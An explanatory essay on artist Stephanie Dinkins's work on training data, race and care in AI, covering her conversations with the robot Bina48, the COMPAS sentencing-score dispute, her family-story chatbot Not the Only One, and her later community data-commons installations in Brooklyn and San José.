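# Stephanie Dinkins on community-owned data, small data and care in building AI

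## Dinkins, the robot Bina48 and the problem of training data

Stephanie Dinkins (born 1964) is an American artist who lives in Brooklyn and teaches art at Stony Brook University in New York. Since 2014 she has made videos, sculptures, apps and workshops about artificial intelligence and race. She trained as a photographer. She told Rasheed in *Building Care into Data* that she never studied data science and had to work out for herself what a dataset was.

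Throughout her work, Dinkins argues that communities should make the data that describes them, which she calls building datasets from the ground up in *FAQs and Glossary* (2025). She also argues that a small dataset made this way can be better than a huge one gathered from everywhere, and that making a dataset should include care for the people it describes, even though this takes a lot more work. She told Rasheed that people usually say you can't build care into data, to which she replies by asking why nobody is trying.

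### What a model learns from

A language model, the kind of program behind most current chatbots, learns from a large body of text called its training data. During training, it predicts the next word over and over, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a better prediction slightly more likely. If most of the text about nurses calls them "she", the model will tend to do so too, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to. If the text hardly mentions a group of people, the model has few examples to learn from and relies on patterns it learned from text about everyone else.

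Suppose someone wants a program that talks like her aunt. A few hours of interviews with the aunt don't contain enough English to teach a program to hold a conversation, so the niece also needs base data, the general language data that a small specialized set is added to. Often she would start with a model that somebody else has already trained and continue training it on the interviews, which engineers call fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes how the model behaves, but the model keeps much of what it learned earlier, including ways of describing people.

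### Conversations with Bina48

Dinkins came to these questions in 2014, while showing her students YouTube videos of ASIMO, Honda's walking robot. The sidebar suggested a clip of Bina48, a Black woman's head on a pedestal, billed as one of the world's most advanced social robots. Dinkins wanted to know how a Black woman had become the model for such a machine. She told O'Dwyer (2023), in *In 'Conversations with Bina48,' the artist brushes with the future*, that most of the people she saw talking to it in other videos were white, and she thought that if they could talk to it, so could she. She called the robot's keepers in Vermont, who agreed to a visit because they extended its range by exposing it to as many people as possible.

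Martine Rothblatt commissioned Bina48 in 2007. She is an entrepreneur and co-founder of the Terasem movement, which hopes to transfer human consciousness to machines. Hanson Robotics built the robot and released it in 2010. Its face and personality come from Rothblatt's wife, Bina Aspen Rothblatt, a Black woman. Its database began with more than a hundred hours of her thoughts and memories, according to Christiane Paul's essay in Mitra's catalogue *On Love & Data* (2024). The software adds material from the internet and from its conversations with visitors. Bina48 is an older and more mixed kind of system than today's language models, but its answers depend just as heavily on what people have put into it.

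Dinkins set out to befriend the robot. She filmed herself sitting face to face with it, both of them in white T-shirts and scarves, and asked who its people were. It called humans its family at one point and aliens at another, and described itself as a humble primate. In Conversation Project NYC's *A Conversation With Stephanie Dinkins* (2018), she said that when she asked about love, family or race, the conversation kept turning to consciousness and the singularity, the hypothetical moment when machine intelligence overtakes our own. On a later visit, the robot asked her for gossip. Puzzled, she consulted the man who looked after it, who explained that more people from the town had been dropping in to chat. The episode shows how conversational data can shape what a robot says.

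In the exchange people usually retell, Dinkins asked Bina48, "Do you know racism?" The robot answered, "Well, I didn't have it," as if racism were an illness, and then digressed. Art21 Magazine's *Robots, Race, and Algorithms* (2017) also reports that it changed the subject. Dinkins told Rasheed that at the time Bina48 could talk about race only on a "politically correct, surface level". This alarmed her because its makers plainly meant well. In Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her*, she asked what people who never thought about the matter would produce if people with good intentions had produced something so flat.

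That worry is reasonable, but the record is more mixed than most accounts suggest. In the Ford Foundation's short film *Conversations with a robot* (2018), Dinkins asks the same question and gets a quite different reply. The robot recalls a time at Baptist college in 1983–84 when someone told the speaker to stay out of sight because wealthy donors were visiting and did not want to see a dark face. This reply is not flat, and it presumably comes straight from Bina Rothblatt's recorded memories. Descriptions of the robot's makers also differ. Wolozin, in *Community, Art, and AI*, describes the robot as often voicing the politically correct thoughts of well-meaning white programmers, whereas Dinkins says in the film that the group who programmed it included a Black man.

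Dinkins concluded from these talks that developers who pull data from everywhere end up using what she called, speaking to Rasheed, the "lowest common denominator" to define people, and more particular stories drop out. This is plausible, because a model reproduces what is common in its training data more readily than what is rare. But Bina48 is an awkward example, because its core was a fairly small collection made with the full cooperation of the Black woman it portrayed, which is close to what Dinkins recommends. The robot's shallow answers could count against her view, since a personal dataset did not prevent them, or she could be right, since the best answer anyone got from it on racism was the one that sounds most like a particular woman's life. Dinkins leans toward the second reading. She grants in the Ford film that the robot is fairly true to its original, but objects that it is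 only "one representative specimen". She responded by starting her own AI, *Not the Only One*, from her family's stories.

### Sentencing software and the "Black tax"

Dinkins's other early example was software that could help to keep people in jail, whereas a shallow answer from a robot in Vermont harms nobody. She lived in Bedford-Stuyvesant, a mostly Black and Caribbean part of Brooklyn, and had heard that judges were turning to algorithms for advice on prison terms. In *Stephanie Dinkins*, she told Leeman that the justice system has already imprisoned a disproportionate number of Black people. She argued that a program that relies on those records repeats the disproportion, so a Black defendant today faces longer in prison because of how courts treated others before. She calls the extra time a "Black tax".

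The reporting behind this was ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (May 2016), which examined COMPAS, a Northpointe product that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. Race is not among them, but one is whether a parent ever went to jail, and the formula also includes education and employment. The reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then checked who faced new charges within two years.

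The software was right about 61 percent of the time, but it more often overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated the risk of white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 percent of Black defendants were rated higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 47.7 percent of white defendants were rated lower risk, compared with 28.0 percent of Black defendants. After the reporters controlled for criminal history, reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score.

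Northpointe rejected the finding in its *Response to ProPublica*, objecting that the reporters had ignored the groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that is arrested again. By its own analysis, the scores were equally accurate for both groups. A higher-risk rating meant roughly a 60 percent chance of rearrest in either group.

Both sides had their numbers right. In its answer to the company, ProPublica reported that 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants were arrested again. At those rates, about 510 of every 1,000 Black defendants are rearrested. The software flags 367 of them as higher risk, along with 220 of the 490 who are not rearrested, so 63 percent of its flags are correct. Of every 1,000 white defendants, about 390 are rearrested. The software flags 204 of them and 143 of the other 610, so 59 percent of its flags are correct.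 The flag is about equally reliable in each group, but among defendants who are not rearrested, the software flags 45 percent of those who are Black and 23 percent of those who are white.

The general relation is

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

where p is the group's base rate, v the share of flags that prove correct, and t the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. Hold v and t equal across two groups with different base rates and the false positive rates must differ. Short of perfect prediction, no tuning of the software gets round this.

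Later writers have mostly accepted that diagnosis. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both parties were right because they measured different things. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) treats the dispute as one over which standard of fairness to apply, and argues in favor of Northpointe's that without it, a judge would have to interpret "high risk" differently depending on the defendant's race. The case for ProPublica's standard is that defendants care about being wrongly flagged, and it is little comfort to them that the flags are reliable on average.

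Dinkins's complaint is about the records themselves, which the arithmetic takes as given. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, its residents will collect more arrests for the same conduct. A score can then predict arrests equally well for everyone and still pass that difference on. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) tested the COMPAS dataset itself for bias, using three methods designed to isolate the causal effect of race, and estimated the bias at between 12 and 19 percent. Such estimates assume that the recorded variables capture everything else that matters, which is a demanding assumption for court data. Still, this is the finding that bears most directly on the "Black tax", and it supports Dinkins's complaint.

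It is less clear whether the software makes matters worse than judges deciding alone. According to *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS did no better than a simple model with two inputs, and about as well as laypeople. A later paper found that algorithms did better than people at the task, though Scientific American reported that researchers on the earlier study disputed that finding. *AgenticSimLaw* also cites Williams, Papp and Brayne, who found in 2024 that COMPAS reduced confinement overall but worsened racial disparities.

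That last result fits the idea of a relative penalty better than it fits Dinkins's stronger statement, in Scientific American, that people automatically get more time for being Black because a machine said so. Broward County used the scores in setting bail. In states where judges did see them at sentencing, they were supposed to use them mainly to decide who was eligible for probation or treatment, but some went further. ProPublica describes the case of Paul Zilly, who was convicted in Wisconsin of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. After seeing Zilly's scores, the judge threw out a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the term by six months, to 18 months, and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS.

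A better collection of stories would not solve these problems. Oral histories can't correct an arrest record, and a fairer COMPAS would need changes in policing or in the rules for using scores. But Dinkins's neighbors could at least learn that such software existed. "If you don't even know, you can't do anything about it," she told Leeman.

### Project al-Khwarizmi

She told them through Project al-Khwarizmi, a series of workshops for communities of color that she dates to around 2016 and 2017. The project is named after the medieval Persian mathematician Muhammad ibn Musa al-Khwarizmi, whose name is also the source of the word "algorithm". A Blade of Grass, an arts organization that gave her a 2017 fellowship, describes artists, young people and elders working with computer and data scientists to develop a web-based chatbot.

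The workshops began with algorithms that people already know, rather than with code. An algorithm is a set of steps for getting something done, and *Project al-Khwarizmi (PAK)*, Stephanie Dinkins' own page on the workshops, uses the example of the instructions that Black parents give their adolescent children for surviving an encounter with the police. The workshops' aims were more combative than the language of care might suggest. Participants were to use this kind of knowledge to design algorithms that interrupt biased systems or, where they could not, to look for ways of turning the systems' biases to their community's advantage.

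From September to December 2017 the project occupied a storefront gallery in downtown Brooklyn. The host's announcement, Recess' *Project al-Khwarizmi (PAK) POP-UP Workshop* (2017), listed the Bina48 videos, diagrams of algorithmic systems, and a workstation and "confessional" where visitors could trace how digital discrimination arises. Dinkins also signed on as a guest teacher in Recess' alternative-to-incarceration program for young people, so some of her students had already had contact with the criminal justice system, where COMPAS is used.

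One workshop shows the change in her thinking. Dinkins had a group of children build chatbots with Dialogflow, an online tool that lets the user supply a bot's lines. Some of the girls filled theirs with "yo momma" jokes. Dinkins told Culture Trip's *Meet the Artist Challenging Human Bias in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that she was delighted, because the girls could see that what you put into the system is what comes out. Supplying lines to a bot is much simpler than training a model, but the lesson carries over. It also suggests that people can do something about bad data. Just as the girls supplied the jokes, somebody supplied the flat answers, and somebody could supply better ones.

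It is hard to judge how far the workshops changed what participants did afterwards, because the accounts of their effect are largely Dinkins's own. She remembers people's ears perking up when they realized that algorithms were already touching their lives. The workshops' effect on Dinkins is easier to trace. By 2018 she was urging people to understand the technology, to try making it, or at least to call it out when something felt off. Making it soon proved difficult because of the available data. In *Stephanie Dinkins, Revisited*, a conversation recorded in 2020, she told Melcher that there are online databases for language, computer vision and much else, but that she never liked how they represented Blackness. She kept returning to the question of whether she would have to build one herself.

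## Not the Only One and the case for small data

In 2018 Dinkins began *Not the Only One*, or N'TOO, a sculpture that talks with visitors and draws on the recorded stories of three women in her family. In her project statement, she planned a first-person memoir in which three people's data would form a single personality. The sculpture's vocabulary and range of topics would grow every time somebody spoke to it.

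Dinkins calls this kind of material small data. She means a limited dataset that the people it describes make or help to make, rather than text that companies gather from the whole web. The announcement for her June 2019 talk, Data & Society's *Databite No. 122*, gave her subject as AI developed from "small and community-focused data". Size and community don't have to go together, though, since a company can compile a tiny dataset about people it has never met, and a large community could make an enormous one. In the glossary for her 2025 commission from the arts organization More Art, Dinkins emphasizes how a dataset is made more than its size. She writes that a "collaborative dataset" comes from open participation and guided curation, and is intentional rather than objective.

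### Forty hours of family talk

Dinkins told Scientific American that she wanted her grandmother's ethos to reach relatives two generations further on, so she, her aunt and her niece recorded conversations in pairs. NVIDIA's *Not the Only One (chatbot) with 3D avatar*, a page about the March 2021 version, gives their total length as 40 hours.

Accounts differ on who the eldest woman is. In her essay for Mitra's catalogue, Christiane Paul says she was born in the American South in 1932, moved north as a teenager and worked in the same factory for forty years. Paul calls the second contributor, born in 1964, this woman's daughter. Dinkins was born that year, so the eldest would be Dinkins's mother. But Dinkins told both Leeman and Melcher that the eldest was her aunt. She must be right, because the aunt's stories dwell on the death of Dinkins's mother, and the same catalogue lists a print from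 the project with "Auntie" in its title.

### Violence in a dataset

At an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute, 40 hours of speech comes to about 360,000 words. That is large for a family archive, but a program that starts from nothing can't learn English from it, so Dinkins looked for base data to build on. People suggested Wikipedia. In *Community Perspective*, a 2024 Schmidt Sciences interview, she objected to how Wikipedia holds knowledge and controls what gets in.

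Dinkins didn't want to use another ready-made option, a collection of film dialogue from Cornell University. In Grantmakers in the Arts' *Arts + Tech* (2022), she explained that film characters speak in heightened, urgent language that doesn't suit ordinary conversation. Worse, she thought, such datasets carry old biases about Black people, which would underlie anything she built about her family.

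Dinkins told Scientific American that labeling and stereotyping in popular media are a linguistic violence. She gave the example of film, where Black actors played servants, background figures, or the friend who supports somebody else's story. She considers being shut out of other roles a sort of violence.

The word is strong, and the harm is harder to trace through the software than she suggests. A chatbot trained on pairs of film lines gets one character's line and another's reply, with no label identifying the speaker as a maid. The supportive friend's lines may also be kind, so a search for abusive language, the subject of *Longitudinal Abuse and Sentiment Analysis of Hollywood Movie Dialogues using Language Models* (2025), could miss the problem. But if Black characters rarely get to talk about their own ambitions or quarrels, the dataset contains few examples for a model to imitate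 when a visitor asks about such things. Nobody appears to have trained a second N'TOO on the Cornell lines for comparison, so we can only guess how much damage they would have done.

Oddly, Dinkins doesn't apply her standard to what visitors say to N'TOO. She designed it to learn from conversation, and people often ask her what happens if visitors say vile things to it. She told Rasheed that whatever gets in reflects the society we live in, and that removing disagreeable content served no bigger purpose for her. So she kept stereotyped films out of the foundation but would let a stranger's insult in later. Perhaps she treats them differently because everyone can hear an insult, whereas film dialogue would have shaped every answer without anyone noticing.

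### Forty thousand lines

In the end Dinkins assembled her own base data from sources that had touched her family, or that her family had touched. Its size is uncertain. She told Schmidt Sciences that the dataset had 80,000 lines, and in 2026 she told Scientific American that it had 40,000 lines beyond the oral histories. Both figures could be right. If a line averages ten words, the oral histories would make about 36,000 lines, for a total of about 76,000, which is close to 80,000.

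On the same assumption, Dinkins's 40,000 lines of base data come to 400,000 words, or four or five novels. The Cornell collection has 304,713 utterances from 617 films, according to a description from Stanford, so hers is about an eighth of the size. Both are tiny next to the training data of today's language models. Talkie, a model released in 2026, was trained only on English text from before 1931, which gentic.news reports as 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 195 billion words, nearly 500,000 times as much as Dinkins's base data. With her interviews included, the ratio is still about 250,000 to one.

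### How N'TOO answers a question

A visitor walks up to the sculpture and speaks. NVIDIA lists proximity sensors, a microphone, speakers and an Arduino, a small circuit board that can read sensors. Software has to turn the question into text and the reply back into sound. The version in Mitra's catalogue is a two-foot-tall cast-glass vessel on a pedestal, with the three women's faces on its sides and an ear-like opening at the top. Descriptions of the finish vary, perhaps because there were several versions. Cooper (2019), in *Inheritance*, describes an onyx-colored form like a conch shell, while Dinkins told Melcher in 2020 that it was silver and sparkling, the family's own Mount Rushmore.

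For the conversation itself, NVIDIA names the "Deep Q&A repository". This is probably *DeepQA*, a program on the code-sharing site GitHub whose default training data happens to be the Cornell film dialogue. It copies the method of *A Neural Conversational Model*, a Google paper. One part of the network reads the question word by word and turns it into a list of numbers. Another part uses those numbers to produce a reply, one word at a time. The probability of a reply made up of the words w₁ to wₙ is

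P(reply | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | question, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program trains on pairs of consecutive lines of dialogue and learns to make the real reply more probable. The training does not reward replies for being true. The paper's abstract reports that the model converses well despite "optimizing the wrong objective function".

Flash Art's *Episode VIII. Stephanie Dinkins and the Art of Deep Learning* (2021) prints a conversation in which Dinkins asks N'TOO four times why it exists. N'TOO first replies that it is going to get some rest. Its second answer gets stuck, offering "a little bit of a little bit of a lot of things" and repeating that it won't be able to do it, and its third is similar. Loops like this are a common fault in programs that pick likely words one at a time, since the most probable continuation after "a little bit of" may well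 be "a little bit of" again.

On the fourth try, N'TOO answers that it is about attracting people to AI who might not be there otherwise, and that it is trying "to model different ways of creating AI". This is by far its clearest answer, but it sounds nothing like an aunt or a niece. Data & Society's 2019 announcement used nearly the same words about the project. N'TOO was probably reciting a project description, or one of Dinkins's own talks, that was in its training data. A network that goes over a small dataset many times tends to memorize stretches of it, so its best sentences may be the ones it mostly copied.

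Dinkins's own reports fit this. She told Scientific American that N'TOO sometimes answers correctly and sometimes speaks in complete non sequiturs. She told Leeman that it sometimes refuses to answer, though a program of this kind has no rule for declining a question.

Some of its accidental outputs are useful, though. While Dinkins was setting the piece up in a gallery, it said "I'm so sad". This shocked her, because her family thinks of itself as happy. She checked the data and found that she had mostly given it her aunt's stories, which were full of her mother's death. She told Melcher that the family barely acknowledged this sadness. Sad words were common in the program's data, which made them likely in its output even though it understood nothing about grief. Dinkins could see where the words came from because she knew the recordings.

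N'TOO talks badly partly because of its small data and partly because it composes its own replies. WildML's *Deep Learning for Chatbots, Part 2*, a tutorial on this older generation of chatbots, warned that programs of this kind make grammatical mistakes, give irrelevant or inconsistent answers, and need huge amounts of training data. The tutorial recommended retrieval instead, where the program picks a reply from a stored set. That would have suited the family's material, because a visitor could have asked about Georgia and heard the aunt's own words, with much less need for base data. But it would have been a way to search an archive by talking to it, and by then Dinkins wanted something stranger. She told Rasheed that she had set out to make a legible memoir and now felt she was nurturing a fourth generation of the family.

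### Is the awkwardness a merit?

Dinkins knows that N'TOO converses poorly, but she told Scientific American that she prefers this to setting her family's history on top of "historic cruelty". Her position is hard to dispute as a statement of what she owes her relatives, because the story belongs to them and the piece's rambling hurts nobody.

She also defends the flaws because of their effect on visitors. People arrive expecting something like Siri or Alexa, and N'TOO doesn't work that way. Dinkins told Leeman she hopes this makes them think about nurturing a system into being, instead of expecting it to serve them from the start. She worries about children who order a smart speaker around and come to expect the same service from the world. Visitors' reactions seem to vary. In the Schmidt Sciences interview she remembers people coaxing the machine and showing it a lot of grace, but she told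 Leeman she had seen people get really angry with it.

This second defense presents a limitation as a merit. Dinkins originally planned a memoir with endlessly changing conversation, but she admitted to Schmidt Sciences that she never got her "true memoir". She added that she could fix it with newer technology, but that this didn't interest her. More recently she told Leeman that the piece was obsolete, even "stupid technologically". Artists often find out what a work is about after it has gone wrong, and she is open about having done so. But the defense does little to support the case for small data, because any broken chatbot might make visitors patient or furious, including one trained on film dialogue. To attribute these reactions to the family's stories, we would need evidence that people treat N'TOO differently from an equally clumsy chatbot trained on other material.

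A better argument for leaving N'TOO alone is that few people would mistake its loops for testimony. If Dinkins fine-tuned a current large model on the 40 hours of recordings, it would speak fluently in the family's voice, and wherever the recordings ran out, it could fill the gap with plausible memories of Black family life drawn from other people's text. A visitor would have no way to tell the aunt's memories from the invented ones.

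### What the relatives agreed to

The interviews affected the family independently of the machine. Dinkins had long wondered how her great-grandfather came to own land in Georgia in the 1800s, and nobody could tell her. She told Leeman that the formality of a recorded interview made people more open, and that her aunt spoke differently to Dinkins's niece than to Dinkins, so the history passed back and forth between them.

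Some of what came out in the recordings was uncomfortable. Dinkins told Rasheed that they include things she had always wanted to know about her family but nobody had wanted to say. Her family answered when there was a recording device between them. She doesn't regard the answers as open information, but they are in the dataset of a public artwork, and she talks about what can be "hidden in plain sight".

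Dinkins's relatives took part willingly, and she says with some amusement that they went along with it because they love her. Agreeing out of love is warmer than accepting a website's terms of service, but it also makes it hard to say no. An aunt who agrees to talk to her niece hasn't necessarily agreed to let a stranger in a museum hear part of the conversation. Some of the stories are largely about the death of Dinkins's mother, who couldn't consent to their use.

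The small dataset makes this problem both worse and easier to fix. N'TOO probably memorizes stretches of its training data, so it could output a private sentence word for word. But Dinkins keeps the system on computers that the family controls, so if her aunt withdrew a story, they could delete it and easily retrain the network. A company would not retrain a large commercial model to remove one person's story.

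### What small data can do

N'TOO is a poor test of whether small datasets are better, because Dinkins used hers for a task that needs far more data. *A Neural Conversational Model* reported only simple conversations, even when "given a large conversational training dataset". Fine-tuning needs much less data, because the model has already learned the language.

Northeastern University describes Warpland 2.0, which fine-tuned a large language model on the work of the poet Gwendolyn Brooks to try to shift what it would write. Northeastern acknowledges that such models are trained on masses of biased internet text from places such as Reddit and Twitter. Fine-tuning adds Brooks's work on top of that text, a compromise Dinkins refused to make.

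It is unclear whether anyone could build a better foundation that was also big enough. Talkie's developers used only English text from before 1931 and still found 260 billion tokens, but that text contains a great deal of what Dinkins means by historic cruelty. A family can read every line of its own transcripts and decide what belongs, but nobody can do that with 195 billion words. At this size, care has to mean choosing sources and writing filters, which is much less thorough than her kind of care.

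Speech recognition is a fairer test because it is a narrower task than conversation. Black users often have to change how they speak before voice software understands them. In response, Howard University and Google created Project Elevate Black Voices, a collection of roughly 600 hours of Black people speaking in their natural dialects, 15 times the length of N'TOO's interviews. Howard owns the collection. According to The Dig, Howard's news site, the researchers met members of each community, worked references to Black culture into their questions, wrote newsletters for participants and drew up guidelines for institutions that use the recordings.

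The Howard project is a decent reply to those who tell Dinkins that care has no place in data, because it shows that people can build a substantial dataset with care. Whether that care improves the software is a separate question. The relevant measure is how many words a speech recognizer gets wrong for Black speakers before and after it trains on the recordings. Even a large improvement might come simply from having 600 more hours of the right dialects, which a hastier project could also have collected. To show that the care itself helped, researchers would need to compare two collections of the same size made in different ways.

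Small collections also have to attract funding while larger companies claim to have already done the job. Meta announced No Language Left Behind, a single model for translating 200 languages, 55 of them African. According to an AI Now Institute piece on frugal AI, investors then decided that Meta had solved the problem and that a small startup could add nothing. But a model can cover 55 languages without translating each of them well, and the people who speak those languages are best placed to check.

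*Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) argues for starting small on grounds other than error rates. Humanities scholars build theories from particular things, such as a poem, a court transcript or an interview with a local elder. Dinkins worked in a similar way with her family, but in the humanities a scholar does the interpreting, which N'TOO's network couldn't do. When it said it was sad, Dinkins had to go back to her aunt's stories and work out why.

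## From a family archive to a public data commons

The relatives who gave their stories to *Not the Only One* knew Dinkins and could ask her to remove one. In 2021 she began asking strangers for stories too, and they need clearer terms.

In *Afro-now-ism*, an essay published in June 2020 during the pandemic and that summer's protests, Dinkins urges Black people to imagine the world as they need it to be and to act on that now, rather than wait for a promised land they might not live to see. She grants that the barriers remain, but she wants people to ask what they would like to create as well as which injustices they are fighting. She also suggests that direct public input could bring more nuanced values into AI, which is roughly what her later projects attempt.

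Around the same time, she began to describe stories as our algorithms, because people use them to instruct each other and to make decisions. Strictly speaking, stories are data, and the algorithm is the procedure that learns from them. Her description still fits a language model better than an ordinary program, because so much of the model's behavior comes from its training data. In *Secret Garden* (2021), an installation shown in a gallery and online, visitors wander among six Black women in a field of flowers and hear stories of a slave ship, a Black-owned farm in the 1920s and the September 11 attacks. Visitors hear more of a story the longer they stay with it.

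*On Love & Data* (Mitra, 2024) describes another work of that year, *#SayItAloud*, in which an animated professor asks visitors what they need to release to move forward. Visitors record video answers in a curtained booth, and the answers join a growing online collection.

When people tell Dinkins that you can't build care into data, she asks why nobody is trying. She also told Rasheed that people who build data systems quickly, to make money or prove a point, get efficiency, but also narrow ideas of what is possible and continued inequities. This is a reason to want care in a dataset, but not a method for putting it there.

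Her 2025 glossary is more helpful. Dinkins defines radical care as an ongoing practice of valuing context, history and humanity over efficiency, and of asking whom a system serves, excludes and harms. She defines a data commons as a shared, carefully tended resource that everyday people create, based on access, consent, transparency and mutual benefit. Transparency, in her definition, includes showing how decisions are made and who has power. By these definitions, care depends on how people gather and keep data, so we can look for it in the terms each project offered.

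### Voting booths in Ann Arbor

*Binary Calculations Are Inadequate to Assess Us* is an app that opened at the University of Michigan's Stamps Gallery in August 2021. According to Visions2030's *Imaginator Start-Up*, Dinkins's collaborators were Neta Bomani and Surya Mattu, one of the ProPublica reporters behind *Machine Bias*. Users filled in virtual cards with text and images that reflected their lives, cultures and values. The app sorted these donations into separate text and image repositories, which Mitra says people could use as an alternative to existing datasets.

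In the gallery, the app ran on iPads inside voting booths. Mitra takes the booths to mean that the public shares responsibility for governing AI. She also stresses that visitors could refuse to give any data, whereas many companies demand data before giving anyone access. Dinkins ran a workshop on the decisions involved in giving data. The freedom to refuse matters, but voters also learn the result of a vote, and that result binds somebody. Mitra describes no way for visitors to decide what happened to their data after they gave it.

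The collection was also hard to use. Dinkins took the project to a residency at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in 2022, and a year later she told the foundation that she was still working on the app. At Bellagio she had concentrated on how to format photographs and stories so that they could become useful data for her and others. An image generator is trained on pictures paired with descriptions, so an uncaptioned family photograph is of little use to it, and someone has to decide what the caption should mention. That choice matters a great deal to Dinkins, because a stranger's label may leave out what the family would have said.

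### A shipping container in Brooklyn

*If We Don't, Who Will?* opened on June 25, 2025, in a yellow shipping container on a plaza in downtown Brooklyn. The project page of More Art, which commissioned the work, lists November 2 as the last day, about a month later than planned. Passersby scanned QR codes to reach an app called *The Stories We Tell Our Machines*, which asked them about things like privilege and personal freedom. They could also go inside and tell a story to an attendant. An image generator turned the stories into pictures for the container's outer screens.

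The generator was an open-source model that Dinkins customized using ComfyUI, a free program. In Stony Brook University's *If We Don’t, Who Will?* (2025), she said that almost anything she put in gave her "a white person back" unless she really worked on the prompts and the model. The reason is simple. When a prompt doesn't mention skin color, the model has to fill it in, and it draws on what it learned from its training data. If c is the prompt and a is a characteristic that the prompt leaves out, the probability of a picture x is

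P(x | c) = Σₐ P(a | c) × P(x | a, c)

where the sum runs over every value that a could take. If most of the training pictures captioned "a woman reading" show white women, P(white | "a woman reading") will be high. Asking for a Black woman reading settles the matter for that one picture. It does nothing for the next person who types "a woman reading".

Dinkins worked on both parts of the problem. She piled up descriptions such as "a woman who is black, brown, peach", and consulted cosmetics databases for the words people use for skin tones. She encouraged visitors to describe themselves as they wanted to be seen. According to Arte Fuse's *Building on What We Have*, she also fed the system Roy DeCarava's photographs of Black life and trained it to recognize African American English. Such training can change the default. The review doesn't mention whether DeCarava's estate agreed, which is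 a fair question for a project about consent.

It is less clear that visitors' stories changed the model. Dinkins writes in her FAQ for the project that contributions help train experimental AI models, but Stony Brook University describes them as material for the pictures. A story used as a prompt produces a picture without changing the model, so the screens would have kept changing as stories came in even if nobody trained a model on them.

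Dinkins also writes that the system reflects each story back to its contributor. More Art's *Listen* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion that September, suggests that this wasn't always clear. The moderator, Nzinga Simmons, More Art's curatorial fellow that summer, said that seeing the image outside makes you wonder how your story fits into it. She meant this as praise and compared the effect to jazz. But contributors who don't recognize their story in the image have no way to judge whether the system represented it accurately.

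### How small were the models?

Answering a question about AI's environmental costs, Dinkins writes that "our models are bespoke, intentionally small, and experimental". She adjusted enough for "bespoke" to be fair, and "small" may be fair for what she added. But she built on a general image model that somebody else had trained, and the white faces came from that model. Such models are typically trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more, most of them from the web.

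The app also offered several languages, including Spanish, Swahili, Tagalog and Amharic. Stony Brook University reports that ChatGPT produced the first translations and native speakers helped refine them. Dinkins defended this by saying that offering the languages imperfectly was better than not offering them at all, and that doing so "honors people". That is a good defense of the translations, but ChatGPT is still a large system, and the environmental answer would be more accurate if it described small additions to large systems.

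For *Not the Only One*, Dinkins had refused to put her family's stories on top of other people's biased data. In Brooklyn she was more pragmatic and used an open model. That choice follows from what she told the Rockefeller Foundation in 2023, that criticism alone won't make AI systems act differently and that people should do what they can from wherever they are. She also complained that companies were taking "a giant ax" to bias by banning whole terms, which could remove history along with the insults. An open model at least let her make finer adjustments herself.

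### Stories in bacteria

*Data Trust* ran at the Institute of Contemporary Art San José from September 19, 2025, to March 22, 2026. The museum's exhibition page credits Antioch Baptist Church and the African American Service Association with facilitating storytelling sessions. Visitors added more stories by recording them in the gallery and through the same app used in Brooklyn. In 48 Hills' *‘Data Trust’ envisions a technology of equity*, Genevieve Quick describes video projections in which the AI arranged and illustrated this material in a style like woodblock prints.

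Dinkins also stored the "Cosmology of the Bay", a collection of Black and brown community narratives, in DNA. She worked with Jeff Nivala, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, and the artist and researcher Alvarro Azcarraga.

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical units called bases, written A, C, G and T. Computers store text as binary digits, so in the simplest scheme each base stands for two digits: A for 00, C for 01, G for 10 and T for 11. In the usual computer code the letter y is 01111001, which becomes CTGC, and the word "you" becomes CTGC CGTT CTCC. A 1,000-letter story needs 4,000 bases. A laboratory builds the strand and inserts it into bacteria, which copy it whenever they divide. To read the story back, a machine lists the bases and software reverses the code.

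Errors can occur when the laboratory builds the strand, when the bacteria copy it or when the machine reads it. At the Brooklyn discussion Dinkins recited some of what came back: "nine, five, divided by 10. Hallelujah, your chorus, blackness explores". In the simple scheme, numbers can get into a sentence when bases change. If the first base of each letter in "you" changes from C to A, the software returns "9/5". If a base is lost, the software groups all the later ones wrongly and the rest becomes nonsense. Nivala and Dinkins may have used a different scheme, and engineers usually add spare copies or error-correcting codes to catch such mistakes.

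Dinkins calls the result "a weird poem" and told Leeman that it was beautiful and recognizable. It may well be both as art, but someone who wanted her grandmother's words preserved might be less satisfied. The garbled version does no harm as long as Dinkins keeps the original text.

Accounts differ on where the DNA ended up. Stony Brook University says it is in bacteria growing alongside okra and California black oak, but also describes it as embedded in the plants. Dinkins told Leeman that "we're going to put those DNA into plants", so that step apparently hadn't happened yet. Quick found very little explanation in the gallery and wrote that this left visitors to decide how far they trusted the artist about things they couldn't see.

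Dinkins wanted to put Black Americans' stories so deep in the soil that they would remain even if the building above them disappeared, and she imagines a forest that holds them. The bacteria carrying the stories may not preserve them, since a story gives bacteria no benefit and their descendants can lose it without harm. If the plan succeeds, people who later regret contributing a story will not be able to withdraw it.

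### What contributors agreed to

The Brooklyn FAQ and ICA San José's *Data Trust FAQ* (2026) make nearly identical promises. Dinkins says that her team anonymizes and randomizes each story before it enters the system. She invites people to share only what they feel good about releasing to the world. "None of this is for commercial use," she adds.

The San José version has an extra paragraph about the telephones in the gallery, on which visitors could talk to each other or to the AI. The system automatically transcribed these conversations and added them to the dataset. In its press release, the museum had contrasted the "deliberate gifting" of stories with their systematic extraction. Transcribing every call is fairly systematic, and having a phone conversation added to a dataset is very different from sitting down to decide which story to give.

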